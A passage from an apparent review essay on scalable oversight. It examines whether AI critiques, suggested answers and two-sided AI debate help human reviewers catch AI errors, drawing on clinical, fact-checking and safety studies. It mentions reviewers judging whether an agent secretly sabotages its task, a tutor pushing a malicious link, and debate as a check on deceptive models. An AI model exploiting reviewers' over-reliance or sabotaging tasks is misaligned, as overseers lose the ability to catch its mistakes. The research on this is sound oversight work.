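Experts gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of officers who had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose officers didn't have it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, though this was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Because failures were rare, even a trial with over 9,000 patients could have missed a modest benefit.

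*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between notes and care in Nigeria. Health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, and could revise it after reading feedback from an AI. A physician then independently examined and treated each patient, and later evaluated both versions of the plan without knowing which was the revised one. The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and were very satisfied with the feedback. Academic physicians who read only the notes also preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. Laboratory tests gave mixed results.

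The difference between the two groups of physicians suggests a problem with studies that score only written reviews. A critic can make a plan more complete and consistent on paper without making it better for the patient. Abaluck and colleagues point out that a written record omits whatever the health worker failed to notice or write down. Evaluators who read only a written critique of a program may likewise overrate a thorough critique that misses the main bug. OpenAI's planted bugs partly solved this problem, because the scorers knew of at least one real fault that a good critique should identify.

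### Faults that are easy to confirm

Tufano and colleagues also tested the effect of a perfect critic. They wrote reviews that named every planted fault and nothing else, and told developers that an AI had produced them. Developers kept nearly all of the comments and usually reported every planted fault. In one program, a function that should have converted numbers to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of 16. GPT-4 had missed this mistake, but a programmer can confirm it in seconds once a comment points to the line. Since the reviews contained no false objections, the experiment didn't test whether developers would delete them.

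The Nigerian health workers were poor at separating the AI's good advice from its bad advice. The AI made 3.75 recommendations per patient. Those on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's choices as towards them. The workers followed about a third of all recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plans closer to the physician's. They were told in training that the AI might be wrong and that they should adopt only advice they agreed with. This warning was not enough, probably because they had no quick way to test the advice. They couldn't try two treatments on the same patient and compare the results, the way a programmer can run a program again with a different input.

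Whether a reviewer can dismiss an unwarranted objection also depends on the content of the objection. In Kim and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on air pollution had not corrected a known bias in its climate models. A scientist rejected this by pointing to the lines and the equation in the paper that correct it. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. This was true, but a specialist dismissed it because laboratories like CERN normally keep such details internal. A reviewer from another field could check the first objection with some patience, but would have little chance of recognising the second as unreasonable.

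Reviewers also have to act on the correct objections. In the Kenyan trial, experts rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%, and the experts considered their decisions unjustified in 72%. In an earlier study of records from 16 Kenyan clinics, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians found harmful AI advice in 115 of 1,469 cases, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 cases, the final notes fully removed a risk in the clinician's first version.

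An AI critic is therefore most likely to help when reviewers can quickly confirm the faults it names and have the time and knowledge to discard its false objections. By the break-even rule, even a fairly inaccurate critic is then worth consulting. CriticGPT's contractors came close to these conditions, since they could run the code and spent most of an hour on each program. The contractors who had to choose between two solutions had 20 minutes and could not run anything. Their problems were also harder and their critic was weaker, so it isn't clear how much of the difference in results was due to their limited ability to check the critic's claims.

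## When do reviewers adopt a wrong AI's mistakes?

Reviewers who can't quickly check what an AI tells them often misjudge when to trust it. They are most likely to adopt its mistakes when it gives them a conclusion with reasons. In two large studies, this kind of help made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Showing people quotations from web pages without a conclusion did not cause this harm. However, most of this research tested verdicts or suggested answers, and only one very small trial tested a critique.

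### Fact-checking with nine kinds of help

In the most detailed experiment, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an AI fact-checker could help people judge 1,918 sentences. The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct.

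The AI split a sentence into separate factual claims, searched the web, quoted relevant passages, explained whether each claim was accurate, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of valid runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence, which predicted fairly well how often the AI was right.

The AI was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, while people working alone averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time. People were right on about 70% of these, averaging 67.3% to 74.1% across waves of the experiment. The researchers concentrated on these sentences because a developer has most reason to ask for a human opinion on them. They are a severe test, since the AI was less accurate on them than the people it was supposed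 to help.

The participants were split into ten separate groups of about 72 people. One group had no help. The others saw different parts of the AI's work, such as its search results, the quotations it had selected, its reasoning, its verdicts or its confidence. One of these groups saw two complete cases, one for the sentence being accurate and one against. The table gives the results for five of the groups.

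| What reviewers saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposed cases | No significant change | No significant change | 64.9% |

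Showing reviewers the AI's reasoning and verdicts together had the largest effects in both directions. Reviewers gained about 15 points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong, a loss derived from the other figures in the same row. By the break-even rule, this help improves results overall if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. The AI was right 60.5% of the time, so reviewers did slightly better overall, but the gain was too small to rule out chance.

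Showing reviewers a verdict with a confidence score, but no reasoning, also made them significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong. This is surprising because the AI's confidence on these 280 sentences was always low. The scores meant that the verdict was little better than a coin toss, yet many reviewers followed it anyway. A verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, also seemed to lower accuracy when the AI was wrong, but not by a statistically significant amount.

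Only the combination of search results and quotations helped reviewers when the AI was right without hurting them when it was wrong. This may be partly because Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by the AI's final verdict, and an AI can draw the wrong conclusion from a good quotation. Reviewers who saw only the quotation could draw the right one. The result therefore shows that the AI was more reliable at finding evidence than at interpreting it on this task, not that people are immune to bad evidence.

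Quotations alone are not always the best choice. If the gains and losses in the table also held for other sentences, the version with reasoning and verdicts would do better than quotations alone once the AI was right more than about three quarters of the time. The researchers found that some fuller versions beat quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident. But on those sentences the AI alone was more accurate than assisted reviewers, so a developer who only wanted correct labels would have had little reason to ask a person.

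The two opposed cases neither misled reviewers nor helped them. Reviewers given both cases were the only assisted group to score below the unaided group, though the difference could easily be chance. Jain and colleagues suspect many people ignored the material. It was twice as long as the next longest version, and nobody had trained the AI to argue for both sides.

### Warnings, bonuses and practice

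Warnings did not prevent the losses from over-reliance shown in the table. Jain and colleagues told reviewers in a tutorial that the AI was still learning and could make mistakes, placed a notice above its output that the content could be misleading, and labeled each verdict as possibly incorrect.

Paying reviewers to be accurate didn't stop them from adopting the AI's mistakes. In a further test, reviewers could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. The bonus raised unaided reviewers' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, so people evidently could try harder. But reviewers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on these sentences than unaided reviewers with the same bonus.

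Practice changed the results more. In a later wave, many of the reviewers had done similar tasks before, and unaided accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences had risen to 74.1%. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Reviewers who saw everything, including verdicts and confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly below those who worked alone. This makes sense, since people who already get more answers right have fewer errors for the AI to correct and more right answers that it could lead them to change. Help tested only on beginners may therefore make experienced reviewers less accurate.

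Practice also casts doubt on the experiment's most impressive result. The researchers let the AI judge the sentences it was confident about and used a majority vote of people for the rest. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, while the combination was right 89.3% of the time with unaided people and 91.3% with people who saw quotations. However, the people with quotations worked later, and some had taken part in earlier rounds. In the later wave, where both groups had practised, the figures were 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations. Dividing the work was clearly worthwhile, but it is doubtful that the quotations helped practised reviewers.

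### Suggested answers in safety tasks

In 2026, Shi and colleagues tested a wider range of oversight tasks than fact-checking, with much newer models than the earlier experiment used. They had 416 people judge 3,957 items, most of them related to AI safety. Depending on the item, participants judged whether a household robot should carry out a plan or refuse, whether a chatbot had deceived someone, which of two replies a user had preferred, or whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its task. Three people judged each item under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's.

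The researchers compared two kinds of help with no help. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested up to three answers, each with a short rationale. The answers appeared in random order and without confidence scores, so that people would consider all of them. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. The person could change these and had to answer the rest.

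Neither kind of help changed overall accuracy much. Committees were right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with suggested answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. Accuracy changed much more on items that the models got wrong. It fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when committees saw Sonnet's suggestions on items Sonnet got wrong, and from 36.2% to 21.8% when they saw Gemini's smaller questions on items Gemini got wrong. On items that the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's suggestions and 11.5 points with Gemini's smaller questions.

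So committees lost around two fifths of their ability to correct the model helping them. Gemini still helped overall, because it was right on about 63% of items, above its break-even point of about 56%. In the terms introduced earlier, both kinds of help reduced the opportunity as well as the risk.

The comparison is observational, because Shi and colleagues collected data for the three conditions in separate studies over about a month, and their records don't show that they assigned people to conditions at random. The people who had help may have differed from those who didn't. But a difference in ability is unlikely to explain the whole result, because more capable people should do better on both kinds of item, and accuracy rose on one kind and fell on the other. The researchers also classified items by an answer each model gave separately, which wasn't always the answer it suggested to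 people.

The effect varied a lot between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a small set of questions about when the law or medicine should treat groups of people differently. But Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions. Sonnet made these suggestions without a search tool, so many were probably wrong, and people may have accepted them instead of looking for the answer.

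When a household robot's detailed plan was unsafe, unaided committees recognised this 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for committees given suggested answers and 84.9% for those given smaller questions. The help made people more willing to let the robot go ahead, which raised their accuracy on safe plans but also led them to approve more unsafe ones.

Giving people several answers to choose from didn't protect them from adopting Sonnet's mistakes. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another suggestion was correct, only 11% of the people who chose a suggestion picked the correct one in the deception task, and 16% in the task about which reply a user had preferred. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so either something in the rationales led them to it or they found the same wrong answer plausible for their own reasons.

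Gemini's smaller questions left people with less to do than the researchers had intended. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people were mostly reviewing finished reasoning. They also reported more confidence than unaided people, which makes their mistakes harder to catch later. The researchers used a rule that chose between the person's answer and the model's by comparing their confidence. The rule chose people more often when they had this help, but its answers were no more accurate than with unaided people.

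### Two answers to choose from

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that people followed wrong suggestions without becoming less accurate overall. The researchers collected 1,886 questions about general knowledge, long texts, science, logic and deception. They picked 191 on which the model GPT-5-mini was least confident, and showed people its two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each. The main results concern 122 of these questions.

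The questions were hard, and unaided people got only 28.4% right, compared with 38.3% for people who saw the two suggestions. Where GPT-5-mini's usual answer was right, the suggestions raised accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. Where it was wrong, accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. When the model was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time, and those answers were correct less often than answers from people who rejected both (22.0% against 28.9%).

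Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. But people with the suggestions did no worse on these questions than people without them, so the suggestions mainly failed to help them correct the model. The study found less harm than the other two, probably because most people would have gotten these questions wrong anyway. Unaided people were right on only 19.3% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 61.5% in the fact-checking experiment. In some cases the second suggestion may also have been correct when the model's usual answer was not. The unaided group is an imperfect comparison too, since the instructions allowed everyone to use the internet and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone.

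The study also tested splitting a task into smaller questions, which GPT-5-mini wrote and partly answered. The model, rather than the person, then combined the answers into a final response. This method worked fairly well for factual questions with several steps, but it produced no correct answers on 17 questions about whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini wrote ten questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, and people can't correct a mistake if the AI leaves out the question they were supposed to answer.

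A model's confidence is one possible guide to when reviewers should be suspicious of its answers. It was a good guide for fact-checking, but across 306 questions about deception, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence predicted whether its answers were right about as well as a coin toss. On such tasks, a developer who sent people only the cases where the model was unsure would miss many of its mistakes.

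### Four reviewers and one critique

None of these three studies tested a critic in the strict sense. The closest was showing reviewers the fact-checker's reasoning without its verdict, which helped when the AI was right and did no statistically significant harm when it was wrong. But the reasoning still explained whether each claim was accurate, so reviewers could easily guess the verdict.

Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, tested an AI critique on a single scientific paper. A machine-learning conference had rejected the paper after its four reviewers scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. ChatGPT-5.1 wrote a detailed critique of the paper's strengths and weaknesses but gave no score. Four new reviewers read the critique and could also open the paper, which two of them did. The four reviewers scored it 5, 5, 5 and 6.

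On the conference's scale, a 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and a 6 is just above it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the long list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored everyone's scores near the middle. All four reviewers found the work easier than an ordinary review, and three thought it improved the quality of their output. The fourth, who had opened the paper, thought the quality was lower and worried that the critique might be biased.

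The scores may have been closer for reasons other than the critique. The researchers picked this paper partly because its original reviewers disagreed so much, and another four people might have disagreed less even without a critique. The trial had no group without a critique for comparison. It also can't show that the new scores were worse, because nobody knows what score the paper deserved. The new reviewers didn't simply adopt the AI's opinion. When the researchers separately asked ChatGPT to score the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8.

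The trial nevertheless illustrates the danger that reviewers who have all read the same critique may agree because they considered the same points and overlooked the same problem. Their agreement then means less than independent agreement would, as with the doctor and the AI that read X-rays in the same way. An editor may still feel more certain about scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6 than about 3, 6, 6 and 8, even if the closer scores rest on less information.

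A critic can make a panel of reviewers worse even if it makes each reviewer more accurate. Suppose an output goes into use only if four reviewers all accept it. If each would accept 30% of flawed outputs and their errors are independent, all four accept a flawed output only 0.8% of the time. If they instead always follow a critic that misses 20% of flawed outputs, each reviewer accepts fewer flawed outputs than before, but the panel accepts 20% of them because all four miss the same ones. Real reviewers would fall somewhere between these extremes, since their errors overlap somewhat without a critic and they don't always follow one.

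Xu and colleagues' results show a sign of this effect. When people had no help, taking the majority answer of three people instead of individual answers raised accuracy from 28.4% to 35.2%. When people had the model's two suggestions, taking the majority answer raised accuracy only from 38.3% to 38.5%. Unaided people probably made different mistakes, which a vote could outweigh, while the suggestions led people to make the same ones. The sample is small, but the suggestions seem to have removed most of the benefit of asking more than one person.

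Quotations may preserve more of that benefit. When Jain and colleagues had several people judge each difficult sentence with the help of search results and quotations, individuals were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 84.5%. These reviewers all saw the same material but had to reach their own conclusions, and their mistakes must have differed enough for voting to correct many of them.

### Why people follow a wrong AI

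Researchers usually attribute these results to anchoring, the wish to save effort, or the persuasiveness of explanations. All three probably contribute, but none accounts for every result.

Anchoring is easiest to see when the order of the suggestions matters. Xu and colleagues found that when people failed to use a correct suggestion on science and logic questions, it was often the second one. People seem to have settled on the first and paid less attention to the other. But order can't be the full explanation, because when Shi and colleagues shuffled the suggestions, people still tended to choose the one the model preferred.

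People may also follow an AI because checking it takes work. According to Xu and colleagues, suggestions were most useful when they made an answer easier to verify. For example, someone who missed an important detail in a long story can find it quickly once a suggested answer indicates what to look for. In tedious tasks, such as evaluating a long chain of nested true-or-false statements, a careful person working alone could get the right answer, but people tended to use a suggestion as a shortcut when they had one. The two peer reviewers who never opened the paper also avoided the work of checking.

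Laziness alone doesn't explain why reviewers adopt a wrong AI's mistakes. In the fact-checking experiment, all nine kinds of help made people spend more time on each sentence, and the bonus for accuracy didn't stop them from following wrong verdicts. They may have spent the extra time reading the AI's material rather than looking for their own.

The strongest evidence for persuasion comes from the same experiment. A verdict alone did no significant harm, but a verdict with reasoning reduced people's accuracy by about 16 points on the cases the AI got wrong. An explanation gives people something to agree with, and an AI can write a fluent one for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. People who have already formed a firm opinion seem harder to persuade, whether the AI is right or wrong. Xu and colleagues found that after reading a long text, some people kept their own wrong answer even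 when shown a correct suggestion.

One case from Shi and colleagues shows how a persuasive mistake can work, and it closely resembles a false objection from a critic. A user had asked a chatbot whether music could have bad effects on hormones, and reviewers had to say which of two replies the user preferred. Both replies made the same four points. One ended by asking whether these resembled something in a movie the user had watched, while the other had a bland introduction and conclusion.

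The user preferred the reply that mentioned the movie, and so did all three unaided reviewers. Sonnet recommended the other, blander reply and objected that the movie question seemed "out of place without prior context". Gemini filled in an answer saying that the movie reply contained an invented or irrelevant reference. All six reviewers helped by one of the two models chose the bland reply.

The objection was probably false, though it sounds sensible. The wording of the reply suggests that the user had mentioned a movie earlier, in a part of the conversation that neither the models nor the reviewers could see. The researchers chose this case to illustrate how help can mislead people, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. The unaided reviewers each reported only 50% confidence. They had no more information than the others, but they hadn't been shown a criticism they couldn't check.

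## Does hearing both sides protect reviewers from a wrong argument?

People who read arguments for both answers are less likely to accept the wrong answer than people who read only the argument for it. But the second argument also makes people doubt correct answers, which is a drawback when the AI is usually right. Most of the experiments that found debate better compared it with a single advocate who argued for the wrong answer half the time, which makes one-sided help look worse than it would be with an ordinary AI.

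### Two plans and two answers

Two AIs that argue for opposite answers resemble the two halves of a group in dialectical inquiry, because each has a reason to bring up what the other would leave out. An executive who hears only the case for a second bicycle factory may never learn that a flood closed the rival's factory. Similarly, a reviewer who hears only that the `/safedir` program is secure may never think of `/safedir-old`.

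But both factory plans could work, or the group could build a third from parts of each, whereas the program either has a security hole or doesn't. One of the two AIs is therefore arguing for something false, usually because the experimenter assigned it that side. Even if a programmer fixed every fault in the program, the AI assigned to call it unsafe would still have to object, and the false claim about "../" would be an effective way to do so.

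Models can argue an assigned side without special training. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that they defend positions they don't endorse, but persuade an AI judge better when the assigned side matches their own view. A model whose views are usually correct will therefore tend to argue more persuasively for the true side. That helps reviewers for now, but the advantage could shrink if developers train models to win arguments.

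### Both arguments, with the model's answer at hand

In the first of two studies, Recchia and colleagues tested whether opposing arguments help people who also know the model's own answer. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, an old version of GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly when asked directly. They told participants only that the model was right most of the time.

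Participants first answered alone and said how likely they thought each answer was. They then questioned the model by chat for as long as they liked and answered again. Half of them also read two arguments before the chat, one for each answer.

People were right 55% of the time before the chat. Afterwards, those who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model's direct answers were right 75% of the time, so neither group did better than it would have by copying them.

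Reading the arguments did reduce the model's influence. On average, the chat raised the odds that people gave the model's answer about fivefold if they had not read the arguments, and about threefold if they had. The researchers had predicted that the arguments would also help people tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but they found no significant evidence of this in the probabilities.

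The accuracy results were more hopeful, because people who had read both arguments were right significantly more often on the questions the model got wrong. If the arguments made no difference on the other questions, an overall gap of four points would mean a gap of about 16 points on these. However, the researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, and each participant saw only one such question, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

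People who had read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities. Their Brier score, which measures how far stated probabilities are from the truth (lower is better), was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the others. The others had mostly deferred to the model with confidence, which helps when the model is right three times in four. With a less accurate model, the same confidence would have made their scores worse.

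Participants corrected the model on 72 of the 192 questions it had got wrong. In 20 of these cases, the model had switched to the correct answer during the chat. In another 40, participants noticed it contradict itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or did both. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that explanations make people rely more on wrong answers, but that inconsistencies in the explanations can reduce this over-reliance. Opposing arguments from the same model are bound to conflict, which may be why they reduce its influence on reviewers. Recchia and colleagues warn that a deceptive model, or one that is wrong in a consistent way, would produce few contradictions for people to notice.

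Participants spent a median of about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up. People with more time and access to sources might benefit more from reading two arguments, since they could check the points where the two disagree.

### Both arguments, without the model's answer

Hearing both sides can lower accuracy if people don't know which side the model would have chosen. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Half the claims were true. ChatGPT read passages from Wikipedia and explained whether each claim was true, and its verdict was right 78% of the time. One group saw this explanation. Another saw one explanation of why the claim was true and one of why it was false, with no indication of which matched ChatGPT's verdict.

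| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation, with the verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both answers | 73% | 56% |

Showing both sides instead of a single explanation raised people's accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 when ChatGPT was right. With effects of that size, showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. ChatGPT was right far more often than that, so showing both sides reduced overall accuracy by about six points. People who saw only the passages did about as well as those who saw both explanations when ChatGPT was wrong and somewhat better when it was right, but the passages took two and a half times as long to read as a single explanation.

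The loss comes from false balance, presenting two positions as if they had similar support when one is much more likely to be true. One false claim in the experiment was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers in career wins. The explanation against the claim gave his correct rank, fifth, while the one in favour only repeated the claim, and some people believed the explanation in favour. The most common reason people gave for their decisions about such pairs (about 42%) was that one explanation seemed stronger than the other. A reader who knew that ChatGPT's own verdict was "false", and that its verdicts were usually right, would have had a better basis for deciding.

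This may explain why Recchia and colleagues saw no such loss. Their participants could press a button to see the model's own answer, so the two arguments added to that information instead of replacing it. Jain and colleagues showed their fact-checkers two opposing cases without a verdict, and this had no significant effect in either direction.

Hearing both sides protected people in Si and colleagues' experiment partly because ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue its assigned side. Both explanations then supported the same answer, and people noticed this and chose that answer. Current models would probably provide this clue less often.

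### Debate against a single advocate

The early experiments on debate gave the debaters information the judge did not have. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people answered questions about a long story they could not see, while the debaters could read and quote from it. With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single human consultant argued for an assigned answer. When AIs took these roles, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single consultant, so debate made no detectable difference. The AIs argued so badly for wrong answers that a single dishonest AI fooled people less than a dishonest human did.

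Better AI debaters changed that. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which used the same kind of task, people chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. The most common cause of error in consultancies was that people failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. An opponent with access to the same story can supply that evidence without being asked.

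Reviewers often have opinions about the question. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and had them judge factual claims about the disease before and after an exchange with GPT-4o. In 448 sessions, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In another 448, one copy argued for an answer chosen at random. In both kinds of session, the judges could ask questions and the AIs had sources to cite.

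Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate improved accuracy by about seven points both for people sceptical of official accounts of COVID-19 and for people with mainstream views. With the single adviser, the sceptics' accuracy rose by five points and the mainstream group's fell by more than seven, mainly because the mainstream group gave up correct answers too easily. When an adviser argued against an answer they had got right, they kept it only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the sceptics. Perhaps the sceptics also distrust chatbots.

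### People who start out wrong

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with human judges, with 507 people in five experiments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both in debates and as a single advocate. The questions were about ten scientific and technical developments that many people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and supersonic passenger flight.

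Participants first said whether they believed a general statement, such as that humans have built aircraft that fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements. In this example, one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that the government had funded research into such flights and dropped it as unworkable. Participants then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Opus or questioned a single copy assigned to one statement, and chose again.

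| | Debate | Single advocate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Wrong at first, then corrected | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Correct at first, then misled | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but the small decline with the single advocate was not. The last two rows, calculated from the paper's percentages, show where the difference came from. The single advocate corrected wrong answers about as often as the debate did, but it also led nearly half of the people who had been right to abandon their answer. Adding a second AI helped mainly by keeping more of the people who were already right from changing their answer.

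The single advocate also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, although they were no more accurate. Debate raised it less, from 58 to 68.

The study's design helps explain why starting accuracy was only 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. Carro and colleagues wanted about half of each group to start with the false general belief, and they dropped some responses at random where the groups were uneven. Someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft have never existed will tend to choose the wrong specific statement too. This design is a good way to test whether debate can correct a mistaken belief, but it leaves a lot of mistakes to correct. The two groups also ended up unequal. Almost half of the debate group held the false belief, compared with 40% of the other group, and the debate group did much worse on the first specific question (20% correct against 37.5%).

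The unequal start explains only part of the advantage. If both groups had started at 50% accuracy and changed their minds at the rates in the table, the debate group would have finished at about 62% and the other group at about 49%. But at the same rates, debate would make people less accurate on average if they were already right more than about 77% of the time. Competent reviewers could well start above that level.

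The 16-point gain is also probably too high. Two more groups read similar debates before going on to a discussion, and their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points, but neither gain was significant. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The number of AIs was also not the only difference between the single-advocate and debate groups, because the single-advocate group had to think of questions while the debate group read a finished transcript.

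### Voting after a debate

In their analysis, Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of people who had seen the same debate, forming 72 groups of three. When they weighted each vote by the person's stated confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With a plain majority vote, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. After the debate, the two methods differed on only two of the 72 groups, so the weighting may add little.

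After a debate, people's confidence was some indication of whether they were right. In a pooled sample, 61.3% of all answers were correct, compared with 74.0% of answers given with a confidence of at least 75. An organisation could use confidence to decide which answers to accept and which to check again.

Discussing the debate in small groups did not make people more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their confidence rose by about five points. When the other two members of the group were AIs, each assigned to one side, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

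### AI judges

Developers want to use weaker AI models as judges because people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues found that this worked much less reliably on the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite significant, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three.

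One likely reason is that the larger models already knew many of the facts. They had little to learn from a debate, but a persuasive argument for the wrong answer could still mislead them. The researchers also instructed some judges to start from a true or a false general belief. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate moved the judges further towards the belief they had been given, making them more accurate if it was true and less accurate if it was false.

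The result is a reason not to use AI judges to predict how people will respond to a debate. A reviewer who has never heard of mirror life can learn something from two opposed arguments even if a model trained on the literature cannot.

### How often is the AI right?

The biggest difference between the hopeful and the disappointing experiments is the quality of the single adviser. Rahman and colleagues assigned their adviser the wrong answer about half the time, as is usual in such experiments. People's accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser was right and fell from 61% to 37% when it was wrong. If those figures held regardless of how often the adviser was right, people with a single adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would be more accurate than the 70.1% they reached with debate.

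That threshold is rough and probably too low. An AI that chooses its own answers makes most of its mistakes on hard questions, where people are also more likely to go wrong, while random assignment spreads the wrong answers evenly. On the other hand, people who knew that an adviser was usually right would presumably follow it more often. Even so, the corresponding figure from Si and colleagues' results is 60%, and many current models are right more often than either threshold on ordinary questions.

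On the questions about new technology, people who read a debate between two copies of Opus, without being told the model's answer, got fewer than 60% right. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, got about 85% right without any debate, so people would have done far better by copying a model's answer.

Supporters of debate can reasonably reply that its purpose is to supervise AIs whose word a reviewer cannot take, either because they may be deceptive or because they know more than the reviewer can check. A reviewer who copies the AI's answer never catches a mistake. For this purpose, accuracy matters most when the AI is wrong, which is also when hearing two arguments has helped most consistently.

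The clearest evidence of the trade-off comes from AI judges. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose which answer to defend, and it chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Weaker models judged its case with and without an opponent. The opponent made the judges much more accurate when Gemini had chosen wrongly, but somewhat less accurate when it had chosen correctly. On reading tasks, where Gemini was right 88% of the time, the judges were more accurate overall without the opponent.

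### Does the debater know something the reviewer does not?

The same experiments suggest that debate helps more when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. When only the debaters had read the article, AI judges were usually more accurate after a debate than when they answered alone. Judges who could read the article did better still. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge questions, where the debaters had no extra information, debate helped judges little or not at all.

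Most reviewers can see the output they have to judge, but debate can still help them when it is too long to read in full. In a contract of several thousand pages, a debater can quote the one clause that matters. This gives the reviewer something close to hidden information, and the reviewer can look the clause up. The reviewer has nothing comparable to look up when two AIs disagree about whether a short summary is misleading.

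### Letting the second AI agree

False balance arises because the second AI has to oppose the first. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed that requirement. One model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution. A second model read the solution and said whether it agreed, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. This setup is close to using a critic that can report no faults, except that the first model also argues for its solution.

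In three of five combinations of models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. The judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before, so the critic did protect them from wrong arguments on these tasks. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than from later rounds of argument.

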